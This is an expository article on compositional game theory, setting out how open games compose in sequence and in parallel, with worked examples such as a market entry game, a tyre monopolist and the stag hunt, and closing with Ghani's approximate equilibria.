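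Functions are the second kind of piece. A function f: X → Y can run forward, as an open game of type (X,1) → (Y,1) that turns a move or observation in X into one in Y. It can also run backward, as an open game of type (1,Y) → (1,X) that takes a value in X from the right and returns f of that value on the left. For example, a 20 per cent tax on winnings is a backward function that sends r to 0.8r. An important forward function copies its input, so a later player can observe a move that also counts towards the payoffs.

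A function has one strategy, which Ghani and colleagues define as a best response to itself in every context. This makes sense because a profile fails to be an equilibrium only when some player would gain by deviating, and a function has no players. Open games of this kind are called zero-player games, and they are exactly the lenses. The press and the bottler are both examples.

The last piece is the counit, which turns an outcome into a payoff. For a set X, the counit has type (X,X) → (1,1) and coplay function C(∗, x, ∗) = x, so whatever arrives on the forward wire goes back on the backward wire. The farmer's problem shows why a game needs one. The decision sends a number of kilograms forward, and a function p converts it into earnings, with p(15) = 27.5, p(30) = 35 and p(45) = 22.5. These earnings are still on a forward wire, so they are an outcome but not yet a payoff. The counit sends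 them back to the farmer as the utility of the decision. The farmer's continuation is then k = p, and argmax gives 30 kilograms.

The result has type (1,1) → (1,1), so nothing enters or leaves it. It has only one possible context, so its best response function reduces to a single relation, as in a classical game. The champagne example also uses a counit to send the money and the shop's price from forward wires back to your friend's coplay function, which uses them to calculate the change.

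### Why wires bend only one way

In a string diagram of an open game, time runs from left to right. Arrows on the wires for X and Y point right, and arrows on the wires for R and S point left. A backward wire can be drawn either above or below a forward one, and wires of type 1 are omitted. A decision with nothing to observe has no wire on its left and is drawn by convention as a triangle. A dot where one wire splits into two represents copying. The counit is drawn as a wire that runs to the right, then bends back to the left.

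A function can be applied before or after this bend with the same result. The farmer's diagram can convert kilograms into earnings before the bend or on the way back, and either way the farmer's utility for x kilograms is p(x). Hedges calls this equation the counit law. A decision cannot be moved around the bend, because a player cannot choose a move after its consequences have arrived.

Wires cannot bend in the opposite direction either. Such a bend would be a game of type (1,1) → (X,X) that took a value arriving from the right and sent it out on the forward wire. The play function would have to output that value, but it takes only a strategy and an observation, so it must produce its output before the value arrives. In a model of betting, this bend would let a gambler observe the winnings before placing the bet. The gambler may know the function k, which gives the winnings for each possible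 bet, but not the actual result in advance.

In diagrams of open games, wires can bend one way but not the other. Mathematicians already had diagrams that allowed both bends and diagrams that allowed neither. Hedges calls categories with this one-way bending teleological, a name suggested by Viktor Winschel. It comes from Aristotle's idea of a final cause, the purpose for which something happens. Hedges proves that stretching and rearranging a diagram, including sliding functions around bends, doesn't change the game as long as no wire bends the wrong way.

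The converse fails, since two games can be equivalent even when neither diagram can be rearranged into the other. For example, doubling every payoff changes the payoff function in the diagram but leaves the players' choices the same when strategies are pure.

Hedges lifts the restriction in *The game semantics of game theory* by constructing "computable open games", in which wires bend both ways and the players' moves and payoffs feed into each other repeatedly until they settle. The drawback is that play can deadlock. In his version of matching pennies, for example, each player can make their move depend on the other's, so both may wait for the other to go first.

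### The system and its environment

The same paper reads an ordinary open game as a contest between a System, which consists of all the players inside the game, and an Environment, which consists of everything outside. Play has four steps:

1. The Environment chooses a state from X.
2. The System chooses a move from Y.
3. The Environment chooses a utility for the System from R.
4. The System chooses a utility for the Environment from S.

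In the champagne example, your friend is the System, and you and the shops are the Environment. You hand over £50, your friend picks the supermarket, the supermarket supplies a bottle and some credit, and your friend gives you the bottle and the change. This last step is the coutility. Who belongs to the System depends on which part of the model is under study. When you are the player under study, your friend becomes part of the Environment.

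A strategy for the Environment specifies an initial state x and a utility for each move the System could make, given by k. This pair (x, k) is a context. Hedges defines a strategy profile as winning against a context if it is an equilibrium in that context, so the System tries to play an equilibrium and the Environment tries to prevent it.

The only strategy profile of a zero-player game wins against every context. A decision with at least two possible moves has no such strategy, because for any strategy the Environment can choose a k that gives payoff 0 to the move that strategy selects and 1 to another. Hedges observes that few realistic games have a profile that always wins, so it is more useful to ask which profiles win against a given context.

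An observer who sees only the moves and payoffs cannot tell who has won, because the result depends on the whole function k, including its values for moves the farmer never made. A farmer who brings 30 kilograms and earns £35 has won if the alternatives would have paid £27.50 and £22.50, but has lost if one of them would have paid £40.

The two prisoners can form a System before anyone attaches a payoff table. The Environment then chooses the table by choosing k. The profile (D,D) wins against the prisoner's dilemma table, but it loses against a table in which each player always does better by playing C. "Winning" is a term from game semantics, and Hedges concedes that it may have no meaning in game theory. Each player tries only to maximise their own payoff, so the players do not cooperate to reach an equilibrium.

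## Composing games: moves in sequence and moves at the same time

To join two open games, we have to work out the context that each one creates for the other. Strategy profiles, moves and coutilities are easy to combine, because fixing a profile turns a game into a lens, and lenses compose. Best responses are harder to combine, because which strategies are good in one game depends on what the players do in the other.

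### The rule for moves in sequence

Let G: (X,S) → (Y,R) and H: (Y,R) → (Z,Q) be open games. The right side of G has the same type as the left side of H, so G's moves can become H's observations, and H's coutilities can become G's utilities. The composite H ∘ G has type (X,S) → (Z,Q). Ghani and colleagues define its strategy profiles, play function and coplay function by

Σ = Σ_G × Σ_H

P((σ, τ), x) = P_H(τ, P_G(σ, x))

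C((σ, τ), x, q) = C_G(σ, x, C_H(τ, P_G(σ, x), q)).

A profile of the composite pairs a profile σ for the players in G with a profile τ for the players in H. If G has three profiles and H has four, H ∘ G has twelve. The other two lines apply the rule for composing lenses to the lenses for σ and τ.

The profile (σ′, τ′) is a best response to (σ, τ) in the context (x, k) if and only if

(σ, σ′) ∈ B_G(x, k ∘ τ) and (τ, τ′) ∈ B_H(P_G(σ, x), k),

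where k ∘ τ is the function from Y to R given by

(k ∘ τ)(y) = C_H(τ, y, k(P_H(τ, y))).

The local contexts of G and H are (x, k ∘ τ) and (P_G(σ, x), k). H comes last, so it has the same future k as the composite, and its past is the move G produces when G's players follow σ. G comes first, so it has the same past x as the composite, but its future has to include H. For each move y from G, the players in H reply according to τ, k gives the utility of that reply, and H's coplay function converts the utility into the value that goes back to G. The bottler's lens converted prices into the press's earnings in the same way, except that here players choose the reply.

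Both local contexts use the old strategies σ and τ, so σ′ must be a good response to τ, not to τ′. The rule follows the reasoning behind Nash equilibrium, in which only one player deviates at a time, by holding one game's strategy fixed when considering a change in the other's.

Setting σ′ = σ and τ′ = τ gives a shorter rule for equilibria: (σ, τ) is an equilibrium of H ∘ G exactly when σ is an equilibrium of G and τ is an equilibrium of H, each game in its own local context. *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (2017) defines open games with sets of equilibria instead of best response relations, so it needs only rules of this shorter kind. Hedges presented the shorter rule in his 2018 lecture as "the magic part".

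### A market entry game

A firm is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. The entrant chooses In or Out. The incumbent sees this choice and, if the entrant chose In, either accommodates it or starts a price war.

| Moves | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 0 | 2 |
| In, then Accommodate | 1 | 1 |
| In, then Fight | −1 | −1 |

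The string diagram begins on the left with a triangle for the entrant, who observes nothing. The entrant's output wire carries an element of X = {In, Out} to a dot, where it splits into two copies. One copy goes directly to a box for the payoff function q. The other goes to the incumbent's box, whose output wire carries an element of Y = {Accommodate, Fight} to q. Two wires labelled ℝ leave q and bend back to the left, one to each firm. The incumbent's box must have an output even when the entrant chooses Out, so the incumbent then makes a dummy move, and q gives (0, 2) whichever move it is.

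We can cut the diagram just to the right of the triangle. The left part, G, is a decision of type (1,1) → (X,ℝ). The right part, H, has type (X,ℝ) → (1,1) and contains the dot, the incumbent and the payoffs, q₁ for the entrant and q₂ for the incumbent. The strategies of H are the functions τ from X to Y. Its play function has nothing to output, and its coplay function returns the entrant's payoff, C_H(τ, x, ∗) = q₁(x, τ(x)). A strategy τ′ is a best response at x if τ′(x) maximises q₂(x, –).

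Consider the profile "In; Accommodate after In". Nothing lies to the right of H, so the entrant's future is simply H's coplay function with τ fixed:

In ↦ q₁(In, Accommodate) = 1

Out ↦ 0.

The entrant's best move is therefore In. The local context of H has In as its past and nothing left in its future. H is itself a composite, however, so we can apply the rule again inside it to find the context of the incumbent's decision. The past is still In, and the future is

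Accommodate ↦ q₂(In, Accommodate) = 1

Fight ↦ q₂(In, Fight) = −1.

The incumbent's best move is Accommodate. Each firm's strategy is optimal in its local context, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

In the profile "In; Fight after In", neither firm plays a best response. The entrant's future is now In ↦ −1 and Out ↦ 0, so the entrant should stay out. The incumbent's context depends only on the entrant's move, so it is the same as before, and the incumbent should accommodate. The best responses to this profile are therefore Out and Accommodate after In. Together they aren't an equilibrium either, because each firm has responded to the other's old strategy, and an entrant who expects accommodation does better by coming in.

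If the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 whatever its strategy, so every strategy is a best response, including a threat to fight that keeps the entrant out. Replacing the 2 with 10 would not change any best response. Hedges omits this payoff from a related version of the game, in which both firms choose at the same time whether to fight or accommodate after entry. In the only equilibrium of that second stage, both accommodate and the entrant gets 3. A modeller can switch to this version by replacing H and keeping the entrant's box. If both firms accommodate, the entrant's future becomes In ↦ 3 and Out ↦ 0.

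### The rule for simultaneous moves

Let G: (X₁,S₁) → (Y₁,R₁) and H: (X₂,S₂) → (Y₂,R₂) be any two open games. Their types need not match, because neither feeds into the other. The composite G ⊗ H has type (X₁ × X₂, S₁ × S₂) → (Y₁ × Y₂, R₁ × R₂), and its first three parts put those of G and H side by side:

Σ = Σ_G × Σ_H

P((σ, τ), (x₁, x₂)) = (P_G(σ, x₁), P_H(τ, x₂))

C((σ, τ), (x₁, x₂), (r₁, r₂)) = (C_G(σ, x₁, r₁), C_H(τ, x₂, r₂)).

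In the tutorial from the CyberCat Institute, parallel composition is "way easier" than sequential composition. This is true of lenses, since neither lens uses a value from the other. Best responses are different, because the composite's future k takes a pair of moves and returns a pair of utilities, and each utility can depend on both moves. To give each game a future of its own, we fix the move that the other one makes:

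k₁(y₁) = π₁(k(y₁, P_H(τ, x₂)))

k₂(y₂) = π₂(k(P_G(σ, x₁), y₂)).

As before, π₁ and π₂ should pick out the entries of a pair, here numbered from one. Then (σ′, τ′) is a best response to (σ, τ) in the context ((x₁, x₂), k) if and only if

(σ, σ′) ∈ B_G(x₁, k₁) and (τ, τ′) ∈ B_H(x₂, k₂).

This extends the idea of the Nash product of selection functions to components that receive observations, pass back coutilities and may contain many players.

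In the prisoner's dilemma, G and H are Row's and Column's decisions, and k is the payoff table. The contexts k₁ and k₂ are the same as in the Nash product, so (D,D) is again the only best response to every profile.

If Column can see Row's move, we compose the games with ∘ instead of ⊗, and new contexts become possible. Suppose Column's strategy is to copy Row. Row's local future then sends C to 2 and D to 1, because Column's reply changes with Row's move, so Row's best move is C. This context can't arise in the simultaneous game, where Column's move stays fixed while Row compares C with D, and D always gives Row the higher payoff. Copying still doesn't make cooperation an equilibrium, because Column does better by defecting.

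### Recovering classical games

A compositional definition of games would be of little use if it contradicted existing results in game theory. Ghani and colleagues state two theorems showing that their definition agrees with standard game theory for two classes of games.

For simultaneous games, take one decision for each of n players, where player i chooses from Xᵢ and observes nothing, and combine them all with ⊗. The result is an open game of type

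(1,1) → (X₁ × … × Xₙ, ℝⁿ).

When players are placed side by side, the strategy profiles of the combined open game are the pure strategy profiles of the classical game. For every payoff function q, the open game's best response relation in the context (∗, q) is that of the classical game with payoffs q, so the two games have the same Nash equilibria. Attaching a box for q and bending its output wires back to the players gives a closed game with the same best response relation. Because the grouping doesn't affect the result, an m-player game next to an n-player game is an (m + n)-player game. The theorem also holds for players with other selection functions. For example, two players who want to make the same move need no payoff box, because their output wires can cross and bend back.

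Payoffs in a sequential game usually depend on every move, but the composite H ∘ G hides the moves that pass from G to H, since Y doesn't appear in its type. In the entry game, the dot solved this by sending one copy of the entrant's move around the incumbent to q. Ghani and colleagues do the same each time they add a player. They copy the whole list of earlier moves, give one copy to the new player, and carry the other forward together with the new player's move. After i players, the game has type (1,1) → (X₁ × … × Xᵢ, ℝⁱ).

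Their theorem for sequential games is that this construction also has the same strategy profiles and best responses as its classical counterpart, for every payoff function. With two players, σ′ is a best response to σ if and only if

σ₁′ ∈ argmax over x of q₁(x, σ₂(x)) and σ₂′(σ₁) ∈ argmax over y of q₂(σ₁, y).

These are the conditions we checked in the entry game. The second condition constrains σ₂′ only at the move that occurs, as with a single decision and in the classical definition of Nash equilibrium.

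The sequential theorem covers games of perfect information, in which everyone sees all the earlier moves. It also requires that a different player moves at each stage, the order is fixed, and the moves available at a stage do not depend on earlier moves. Chess is not covered, because each player moves many times and the legal moves depend on the position. The entry game fits only because of the dummy move. Ghani and colleagues say that each restriction can be relaxed, generally by adding composition operators, and they do not claim that ∘ and ⊗ are enough for every purpose.

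In his 2018 lecture, Hedges announced a much broader result, which he called the "fundamental theorem of compositional game theory". It concerns closed games built from decisions and zero-player games with finitely many uses of ∘ and ⊗. According to the theorem, these games correspond to extensive-form games of finite depth, including games of imperfect information, and have the same strategy profiles and pure Nash equilibria. But in *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021) wrote that there had been no convincing way to convert extensive-form games into open games until their paper. They also reported that an earlier proof for perfect-information games had taken eight pages.

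Because the theorems guarantee agreement, open games predict nothing new about the games the theorems cover. Hedges proves a version of the theorem for simultaneous moves and concedes that a reader might wonder what the abstraction was for, since the proof works through the payoffs by hand, much as a classical proof would. He answers that the theorem translates Nash equilibrium into the language of composition, where it can be combined with other constructions.

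Classical game theory separates the description of a game from its analysis, so one can take a single game tree and look for its Nash equilibria, its correlated equilibria or something else. Open games are less flexible in this respect. Hedges points out that ∘ and ⊗ already contain a choice of equilibrium concept, pure Nash equilibrium, because they build each local context as if the players knew the strategies in the other component.

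### A monopolist and two car makers

Real markets mix the two kinds of composition. In the tyre example from Ghani and colleagues, the monopolist's wire splits into three copies, one for each of the two car makers and one for the payoff box. The car makers choose at the same time, so ⊗ joins them, and ∘ joins the successive stages.

Ghani and colleagues give no numbers, so suppose the monopolist charges 1 or 4 for a set of tyres, and each car maker builds one or two cars. If the car makers build n cars in total, each car sells for 7 − n. There are no other costs. In one strategy profile, the monopolist charges 4, and each car maker plans to build two cars if tyres cost 1 and one car if they cost 4.

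The monopolist's local future includes the car makers' replies. A price of 1 leads to four cars and earns 4, while a price of 4 leads to two cars and earns 8, so charging 4 is optimal. Each car maker's past is the price of 4, and its future holds the rival's output at one car. Building one car earns 7 − 2 − 4 = 1, while building two earns 2 × (7 − 3 − 4) = 0. One car is optimal for both, so the profile is an equilibrium. The rule for ∘ lets the monopolist anticipate the replies, and the rule for ⊗ stops each car maker from assuming that its rival would react.

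The usual representation is a game tree with imperfect information. With these numbers, it has one branching point for the monopolist, two for the first car maker, four for the second and eight endpoints. The modeller then groups the second car maker's four branching points into two information sets, one for each tyre price. The tree also has to place one car maker before the other, although neither actually moves first. Ghani and colleagues suggest that the open game is a more appropriate representation, because a market is made up of suppliers, competitors and buyers.

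To add a third car maker, a modeller puts another box beside the other two and adds another copy of the price on the wire, leaving the existing players' boxes unchanged. The payoff box has to change, though, because profits depend on everyone's output. Hedges calls it a "reasonable" complaint that one learns little about a game from its string diagram alone. The diagram of the tyre market shows who observes what and whose payoffs depend on which moves, but we still had to calculate the local contexts to find the equilibria.

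### Brackets and relabelling

String diagrams have no brackets, because in a row of three boxes it should make no difference which joint comes first. For open games, this is not quite true. The two sets of strategy profiles are

Σ of I ∘ (H ∘ G) = (Σ_G × Σ_H) × Σ_I

Σ of (I ∘ H) ∘ G = Σ_G × (Σ_H × Σ_I).

A profile in the first set has the form ((σ, τ), υ), and a profile in the second has the form (σ, (τ, υ)). Both list the same three strategies, but the pairs are nested differently, so they are different mathematical objects. The two composites are therefore different open games by definition.

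The two ways of bracketing the composite of G, H and I give the same game, up to relabelling the strategy profiles. Composition of lenses is exactly associative, so the play and coplay functions match after the relabelling. The local contexts match too. Whichever pair we compose first, the past of H is the move that G makes under σ, and its future is k ∘ υ, the composite's future composed with I. The best responses are therefore the same.

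The other rules for string diagrams have the same problem. Joining a game to a plain wire adds a second entry, always ∗, to every profile. In a square of four games, building the rows first groups the strategies differently from building the columns first. Hedges proves that in each of these cases a relabelling of profiles turns one game into the other. The problem remains in newer versions of the theory, which use parametrised lenses, because the brackets reappear in the parameters.

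Modellers can ignore the brackets and treat games that differ only by a relabelling as the same, and Ghani and colleagues consider this perfectly successful in practice. But the theorem that open games form a symmetric monoidal category, and so obey the rules for boxes and wires, needs actual equations between games. To get these, they call two games of the same type equivalent if a one-to-one matching between their profiles preserves the play function, the coplay function and the best response relation in every context. They then take a quotient, which means treating each class of equivalent games as a single box. *Compositional Game Theory, Compositionally* (2021) also identifies games whose strategy sets match in this way when it states that open games form such a category.

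### When different games become equal

The quotient removes the brackets, but it also removes differences that matter. The prisoner's dilemma, as a closed game, has four profiles, and the best response to each is (D,D). A game in which one player chooses a number from {1, 2, 3, 4} and receives that number as a payoff also has four profiles, and the best response to each is 4. We can match (D,D) with 4 and the other three profiles with 1, 2 and 3 in any order. This matching preserves the best responses, and the play and coplay functions are trivial because both games are closed, so the two games are equal after the quotient.

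Ghani and colleagues give this example and call it a strange but technical consequence. The equivalence loses the reason people study the prisoner's dilemma, which is that its players miss an outcome both prefer. The single player, by contrast, gets the best payoff available. The definition also equates the dilemma with a game in which one agent chooses both prisoners' moves and maximises the sum of their payoffs. The best response to every profile in that game is (C,C), and swapping (C,C) with (D,D) while leaving the other two profiles alone turns it into the prisoner's dilemma.

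The quotient treats the two games as equivalent only after they are closed. Before anyone attaches payoffs, the two prisoners form an open game with two utility wires on the right, while the player who picks a number has only one. The open games therefore have different types, and games of different types are never equivalent. Closing the games removes these wires. The best response relation that remains is enough to find equilibria, but it doesn't record how many players there are or what they receive.

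A bicategory avoids the false equation. Besides boxes and wires, it has arrows between boxes of the same type. In Hedges's version, an arrow is a function from the profiles of one game to the profiles of another that keeps the same lenses and preserves best responses. A relabelling is a reversible arrow. The composites I ∘ (H ∘ G) and (I ∘ H) ∘ G then remain different games with a reversible arrow between them, as do the prisoner's dilemma and the game of picking a number. The games in each pair are isomorphic, which means that they have the same structure in every respect that the arrows preserve, but they are not equal, so a modeller can still treat them as separate.

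Bicategories become notoriously complicated when ⊗ is included, so Ghani and colleagues chose the quotient. Hedges instead proves that open games form a double category, whose axioms are usually easier to check. This double category also has arrows between games of different types, which use lenses to translate between the games' boundaries. Its natural diagrams are surfaces in three dimensions, and Hedges expected that making them rigorous would take much further work.

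Neither structure adds a list of players to a game's definition. The prisoner's dilemma and the game of picking a number stay separate because nobody has declared them equal. Capucci, Ghani and their co-authors identify the lack of an explicit notion of player as a weakness of the original theory, and they add one by attaching a strategy and a reward to each named player.

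## Why the equilibria of the parts do not give the equilibria of the whole

If we know the best responses of open games G and H in every context, we can use the composition rules to work out the best responses of H ∘ G and G ⊗ H in every context. But knowing the equilibria that G and H have in one particular setting is not enough to work out the equilibria of a compound. Ghani and colleagues make this point in their introduction, where they warn that locally optimal moves may not be globally optimal.

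The versions of the theory that record only equilibria, and not best responses, also compose, because they record the equilibria for every context. Composition fails only when we know the equilibria in one context and not in the others.

### Two players who look alike

If we replace Row in the prisoner's dilemma with a player who defects whatever the payoffs are, the new player's selection function returns {D} for every k. The only equilibrium is still (D,D), because D is the only move the new Row accepts and D is Column's best response to it. The two games also have the same best response relation, which links every profile only to (D,D).

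Now raise the payoffs for joint cooperation from 2 to 4 and leave the rest of the table alone.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Row plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if both go after it (C), but either can chase hares instead (D). If Column plays C, a maximising Row gets 4 from C and 3 from D. If Column plays D, Row gets 0 from C and 1 from D. With two maximisers, the equilibria are therefore (C,C) and (D,D). With the Row who always defects, the only equilibrium is (D,D).

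This example proves that a part's equilibria in one setting are not enough to calculate the equilibria of the whole. Suppose a rule could calculate the equilibria of the stag hunt from its payoffs, a description of Column, and the equilibria of Row's game with the old payoffs. Its inputs would be the same for both Rows, so it would give the same answer for both, but the correct answers differ. Adding the whole best response relation of the old game would not help, because that is also the same for both Rows.

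The two Rows are different open games before anyone attaches a payoff table. Their responses agree in both contexts that arise in the prisoner's dilemma, one where C gives Row 0 and D gives 1, and one where C gives 2 and D gives 3. They disagree when C gives 4 and D gives 3, a context that arises only in the stag hunt. Someone who saw only the prisoner's dilemma could not tell whether Row defected because of the payoffs or would have defected anyway.

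### Joining equilibria directly

In special cases, the equilibria of the parts do combine. *A Notion of Game Composition and Incorporation*, by Xie and Ong, builds a many-player game out of two-player games, one for each pair of players. Each player uses the same strategy in all their games, and their total payoff is a weighted sum of the payoffs from each. If every weight is 1, the result is a polymatrix game. A strategy that is a best response to each opponent separately maximises every term in the sum, and so maximises the sum. Equilibria of the two-player games therefore combine into an equilibrium of the large game if each player's strategy is the same in all of them.

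Xie and Ong prove that the equilibria of the parts do not always give the equilibria of the whole when the weights can depend on the players' moves. For example, a move with payoff 2 and weight 1 is better in the small game than a move with payoff 1 and weight 3, but worse once the payoffs are weighted. They show that the equilibria of the parts do give those of the whole when the weights are restricted.

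Even in a polymatrix game, an equilibrium of the whole need not be an equilibrium of every part. Suppose one move earns a player 10 against the first opponent and 3 against the second, while another earns 4 and 5. The player should choose the first move, which earns 13 in total rather than 9, even though the other move earns more against the second opponent. Someone who looked only for equilibria of the small games would miss this equilibrium.

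### A forecast that is always right

Two components can produce the same play in every equilibrium and still have different effects on the rest of a game. Bolt, Hedges and Winschel (2018), in *The algebra of predicting agents*, construct an example from a player with the fixed-point rule, who aims to predict a value correctly. We can add such a forecaster to the cake-cutting game. The chooser then reads a report the forecaster wrote beforehand instead of seeing the cut, and the forecaster wants only to be right. In equilibrium the report matches the cut, so the chooser gets the same information as from a plain wire.

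Suppose the cutter cuts evenly, and the chooser plans to take the left piece after "uneven" and the right piece after "even". With a plain wire, this is an equilibrium. If the cutter cut unevenly, the chooser would take the larger left piece, and the cutter would get a quarter of the cake rather than half. With the forecaster, the report would still be "even" after an uneven cut. The chooser would take the right piece and leave the cutter with three quarters, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

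For Bolt and colleagues, the example shows that what makes a profile an equilibrium depends on behaviour outside equilibrium.

### The charge of triviality

A sceptic could object that open games compose only because each component includes its response to every possible future. On this view, the interaction between the parts made games hard to compose, and the modeller has simply written that interaction into the parts in advance.

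The general form of this objection comes from the study of language. *Compositionality in Context* (Baltag, van Benthem and Westerståhl, 2020) discusses a theorem by the logician Wilfrid Hodges (not the game theorist Jules Hedges). Suppose we know what some expressions in a language mean, and every other expression occurs inside one of these. We can then define the value of any expression by what it contributes to all the expressions that contain it. Hodges proved that these values always compose.

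The same trick works for games. We could call two components equivalent if swapping one for the other never changed the equilibria of any complete game. Equivalent components would then be interchangeable by definition, and we would have learned nothing about games. The mere existence of a compositional description is therefore less surprising than Ghani and colleagues suggest.

Baltag and colleagues also quote a reply from the computer scientist Samson Abramsky, who calls parameterisation the key to compositionality. He accepts that one could take it "to the point of trivialization", but argues that finding the right parameters usually takes real insight. For open games, the parameter is the context, which *The game semantics of game theory* describes as a "compressed representation" of the situation in which a game takes place.

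The compression can be large. A context for Row consists of two numbers, the payoffs from C and D, whether Row faces one opponent or a thousand. A maximiser's response to every possible future is then a rule with three cases: C is better, D is better, or they are equal. The context also contains no unnecessary detail. Suppose two components have the same strategies and the same lenses but different equilibria in some context (x, k). Both x and k are lenses, so we can attach them to the two components and get two complete games with different equilibria. A description that ignored this difference would be wrong about at least one of those games.

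The compression is weaker for a component with many outputs. If ten players each choose between two moves and the component outputs all ten moves, k must specify ten payoffs for each of 1,024 combinations of moves. Open games are therefore most useful where a complicated component affects the rest of the model through only a few wires.

Hedges lists as an advantage of open games that they treat a system and its context explicitly. In a blog post quoted in Lambda the Ultimate's *On compositionality* (2018), he contrasts compositionality with emergence and calls it worth "going to extreme lengths to achieve". He also organised a workshop on non-compositionality with Matteo Capucci, which Bumpus (2023) mentions in *How Naïve Dynamic Programming can Fail*.

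The practical benefit is that a modeller can check a strategy profile one component at a time. The Open Game Engine, a program for analysing open games, works this way. According to the CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025), passing payoff functions back through components is one of the main tasks of the engine's backend, because equilibrium checking requires it.

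### What composition leaves open

A compound game can have no equilibrium even when each of its parts has one in every context. A single decision by a maximiser with finitely many moves always has an equilibrium, because some move is always best. But two such decisions composed with the payoffs of matching pennies have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Nash's theorem guarantees one in mixed strategies, but that guarantee does not follow from composing the parts.

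Composition doesn't determine which equilibrium will be played either. Suppose that before the stag hunt a trader can pay 1 to hire a cart, which brings in 3 if the hunters catch a stag and nothing otherwise. Hiring the cart gains the trader 2 if the hunters play (C,C) and loses 1 if they play (D,D). The composition rules determine the trader's best move for each pair of strategies the hunters might play, but not which pair the trader should expect.

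Both composition rules also leave out joint deviations, because they hold the other component's strategy fixed. The profile (D,D) is an equilibrium of the stag hunt, although each hunter's payoff would rise from 1 to 4 if they switched together. A modeller who expects the hunters to make binding agreements has to replace them with a single player who makes both moves.

Checking an equilibrium is much easier than finding one, because the number of profiles to search grows quickly with the number of players. Ghani and colleagues point out that the known hardness results usually concern games presented as a single table. They hope that algorithms could exploit the structure of a composed game, but they suggest this as a direction for research and do not prove a speed-up.

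Some games also have little structure to exploit. A two-player game with a large payoff table consists of two decisions and one payoff box, so splitting the game into these parts does not divide the table. *Lipschitz Continuity and Approximate Equilibria* (2015) cites a proof that, unless P = PPAD, no algorithm can find even approximate mixed equilibria of such games in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method.

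### Optimal for nearly the right payoffs

Approximate equilibria are still useful, because modellers rarely know payoffs exactly and may not need an exact answer. The usual definition allows each player to miss out on a gain of at most ε. For a single maximiser it gives the selection function

ε-argmax(k) = {x : k(x) ≥ k(y) − ε for every y in X}.

Ghani takes a different approach. He keeps the player's rule for choosing moves and changes the payoffs. For any selection function s, he defines a new one, T_ε s, by

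x ∈ (T_ε s)(k) if and only if x ∈ s(k′) for some k′ within ε of k.

Two functions are within ε of each other if their values differ by at most ε at every move. A move is therefore acceptable if it is exactly optimal for some payoff function within ε of the true one. Ghani first planned to accept moves that are close to an optimal move, but he found that this approach had worse mathematical properties.

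In the prisoner's dilemma, if Column defects, Row gets 0 from C and 1 from D. Switching to D gains 1, so the usual definition accepts C only when ε is at least 1. Ghani's definition lets us move each payoff by up to ε. With ε = 1/2, we can raise the payoff from C and lower the payoff from D so that both are 1/2. C is then tied for best, so T_ε accepts it. The same happens if Column cooperates, since the payoffs of 2 and 3 can both become 2.5.

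Ghani proves that T_ε(argmax) accepts every move in ε-argmax and no move outside 2ε-argmax. To prove the first part, Ghani raises only the payoff of the move in question. If we also lower the payoffs of all the other moves by ε, as in the example, we can show that T_ε(argmax) is exactly 2ε-argmax when payoffs are real numbers. For a single maximiser, the new definition therefore differs from the old one only by a factor of two in ε.

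Unlike the usual definition, T_ε also applies to players who do not maximise. Suppose a forecaster predicts a temperature x, the actual temperature is k(x), and the forecaster uses the fixed-point rule x = k(x). The usual definition measures how far a player's payoff falls short of the maximum, and this forecaster has no payoff. T_ε accepts x if some function within ε of k has x as a fixed point, which means the forecast is right to within ε degrees.

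The parameter ε behaves like an error margin. T₀s equals s, increasing ε never removes a move, and any move allowed after approximating first by δ and then by ε is also allowed after approximating once by δ + ε.

### Approximation for simultaneous moves

For two games played simultaneously, Ghani proves that

T_ε(G ⊗ H) = T_εG ⊗ T_εH,

provided that equality of moves is decidable. This means that there is a procedure for telling whether two moves are the same. Any finite set of moves that we can list without repetition has one. Ghani needs the condition because his proof defines a new payoff function case by case, depending on whether a move equals the one under examination. In ordinary mathematics, where any two things are either equal or not, it excludes nothing.

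The equation is not obvious, because the left side allows one small change to the payoff function that both games share, while the right side allows each game a separate change to its own local context. These separate changes do not conflict, as the profile (C,C) in the prisoner's dilemma illustrates. Row needs its own two payoffs to become equal in the column where Column cooperates, and Column needs its own two to become equal in the row where Row cooperates. Making both changes at ε = 1/2 gives this table.

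| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 2.5 |
| Row plays D | 2.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two changes overlap only in the top left cell, where one affects Row's payoff and the other affects Column's. Both can therefore be made in the same table, and (C,C) is an exact equilibrium of that table. The same method works for every other profile, so at ε = 1/2 the approximation no longer excludes any of the four.

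The result depends on how we measure the distance between pairs of payoffs. Ghani uses the larger of the two differences. If we used their sum, which Ghani mentions as an alternative, the top left cell would have moved by 1. The smallest ε that made (C,C) an equilibrium of the whole would then be 2/3, but each player separately would still need only 1/2, so the equation would fail.

The equation extends from selection functions to open games if we define T_εG as the game with the same strategies and lenses as G, whose equilibria for a continuation k are the profiles that are equilibria of G for some continuation within ε of k. For maximisers who move simultaneously, these are the usual 2ε-equilibria. The equation lets us calculate the equilibria of T_εG component by component, for players of any kind.

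### Approximation for sequential moves

For games played in sequence, Ghani proves only one direction:

T_ε(H ∘ G) ⊆ T_εH ∘ T_εG.

Every approximate equilibrium of the whole consists of approximate equilibria of the parts. The proof traces a small change to the payoffs at the right-hand end back through H to G. This works only if H does not magnify the change, so Ghani restricts the theory to "short" lenses, which never increase the distance between two values as they pass them back.

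Many economic models break this restriction. In the apple juice example, the press subtracts a fixed fee from what it receives, so its lens is short. The bottler's lens is not short, because the bottler multiplies the price of a bottle by the number of bottles. With 20 bottles, an error of 10p in the price becomes an error of £2 in the payment to the press. A modeller could satisfy the restriction by measuring prices on a larger scale, but a given ε would then allow a much smaller error in the price of a bottle.

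The converse fails because of the payoffs between G and H. If σ is an equilibrium of T_εG, then it is an exact equilibrium of G for some payoff function close to k ∘ τ. To get an approximate equilibrium of the whole, we would have to produce this function by changing k slightly and leaving H alone, which may be impossible. A small example shows that the converse is false, though Ghani writes only that a proof of it is unlikely.

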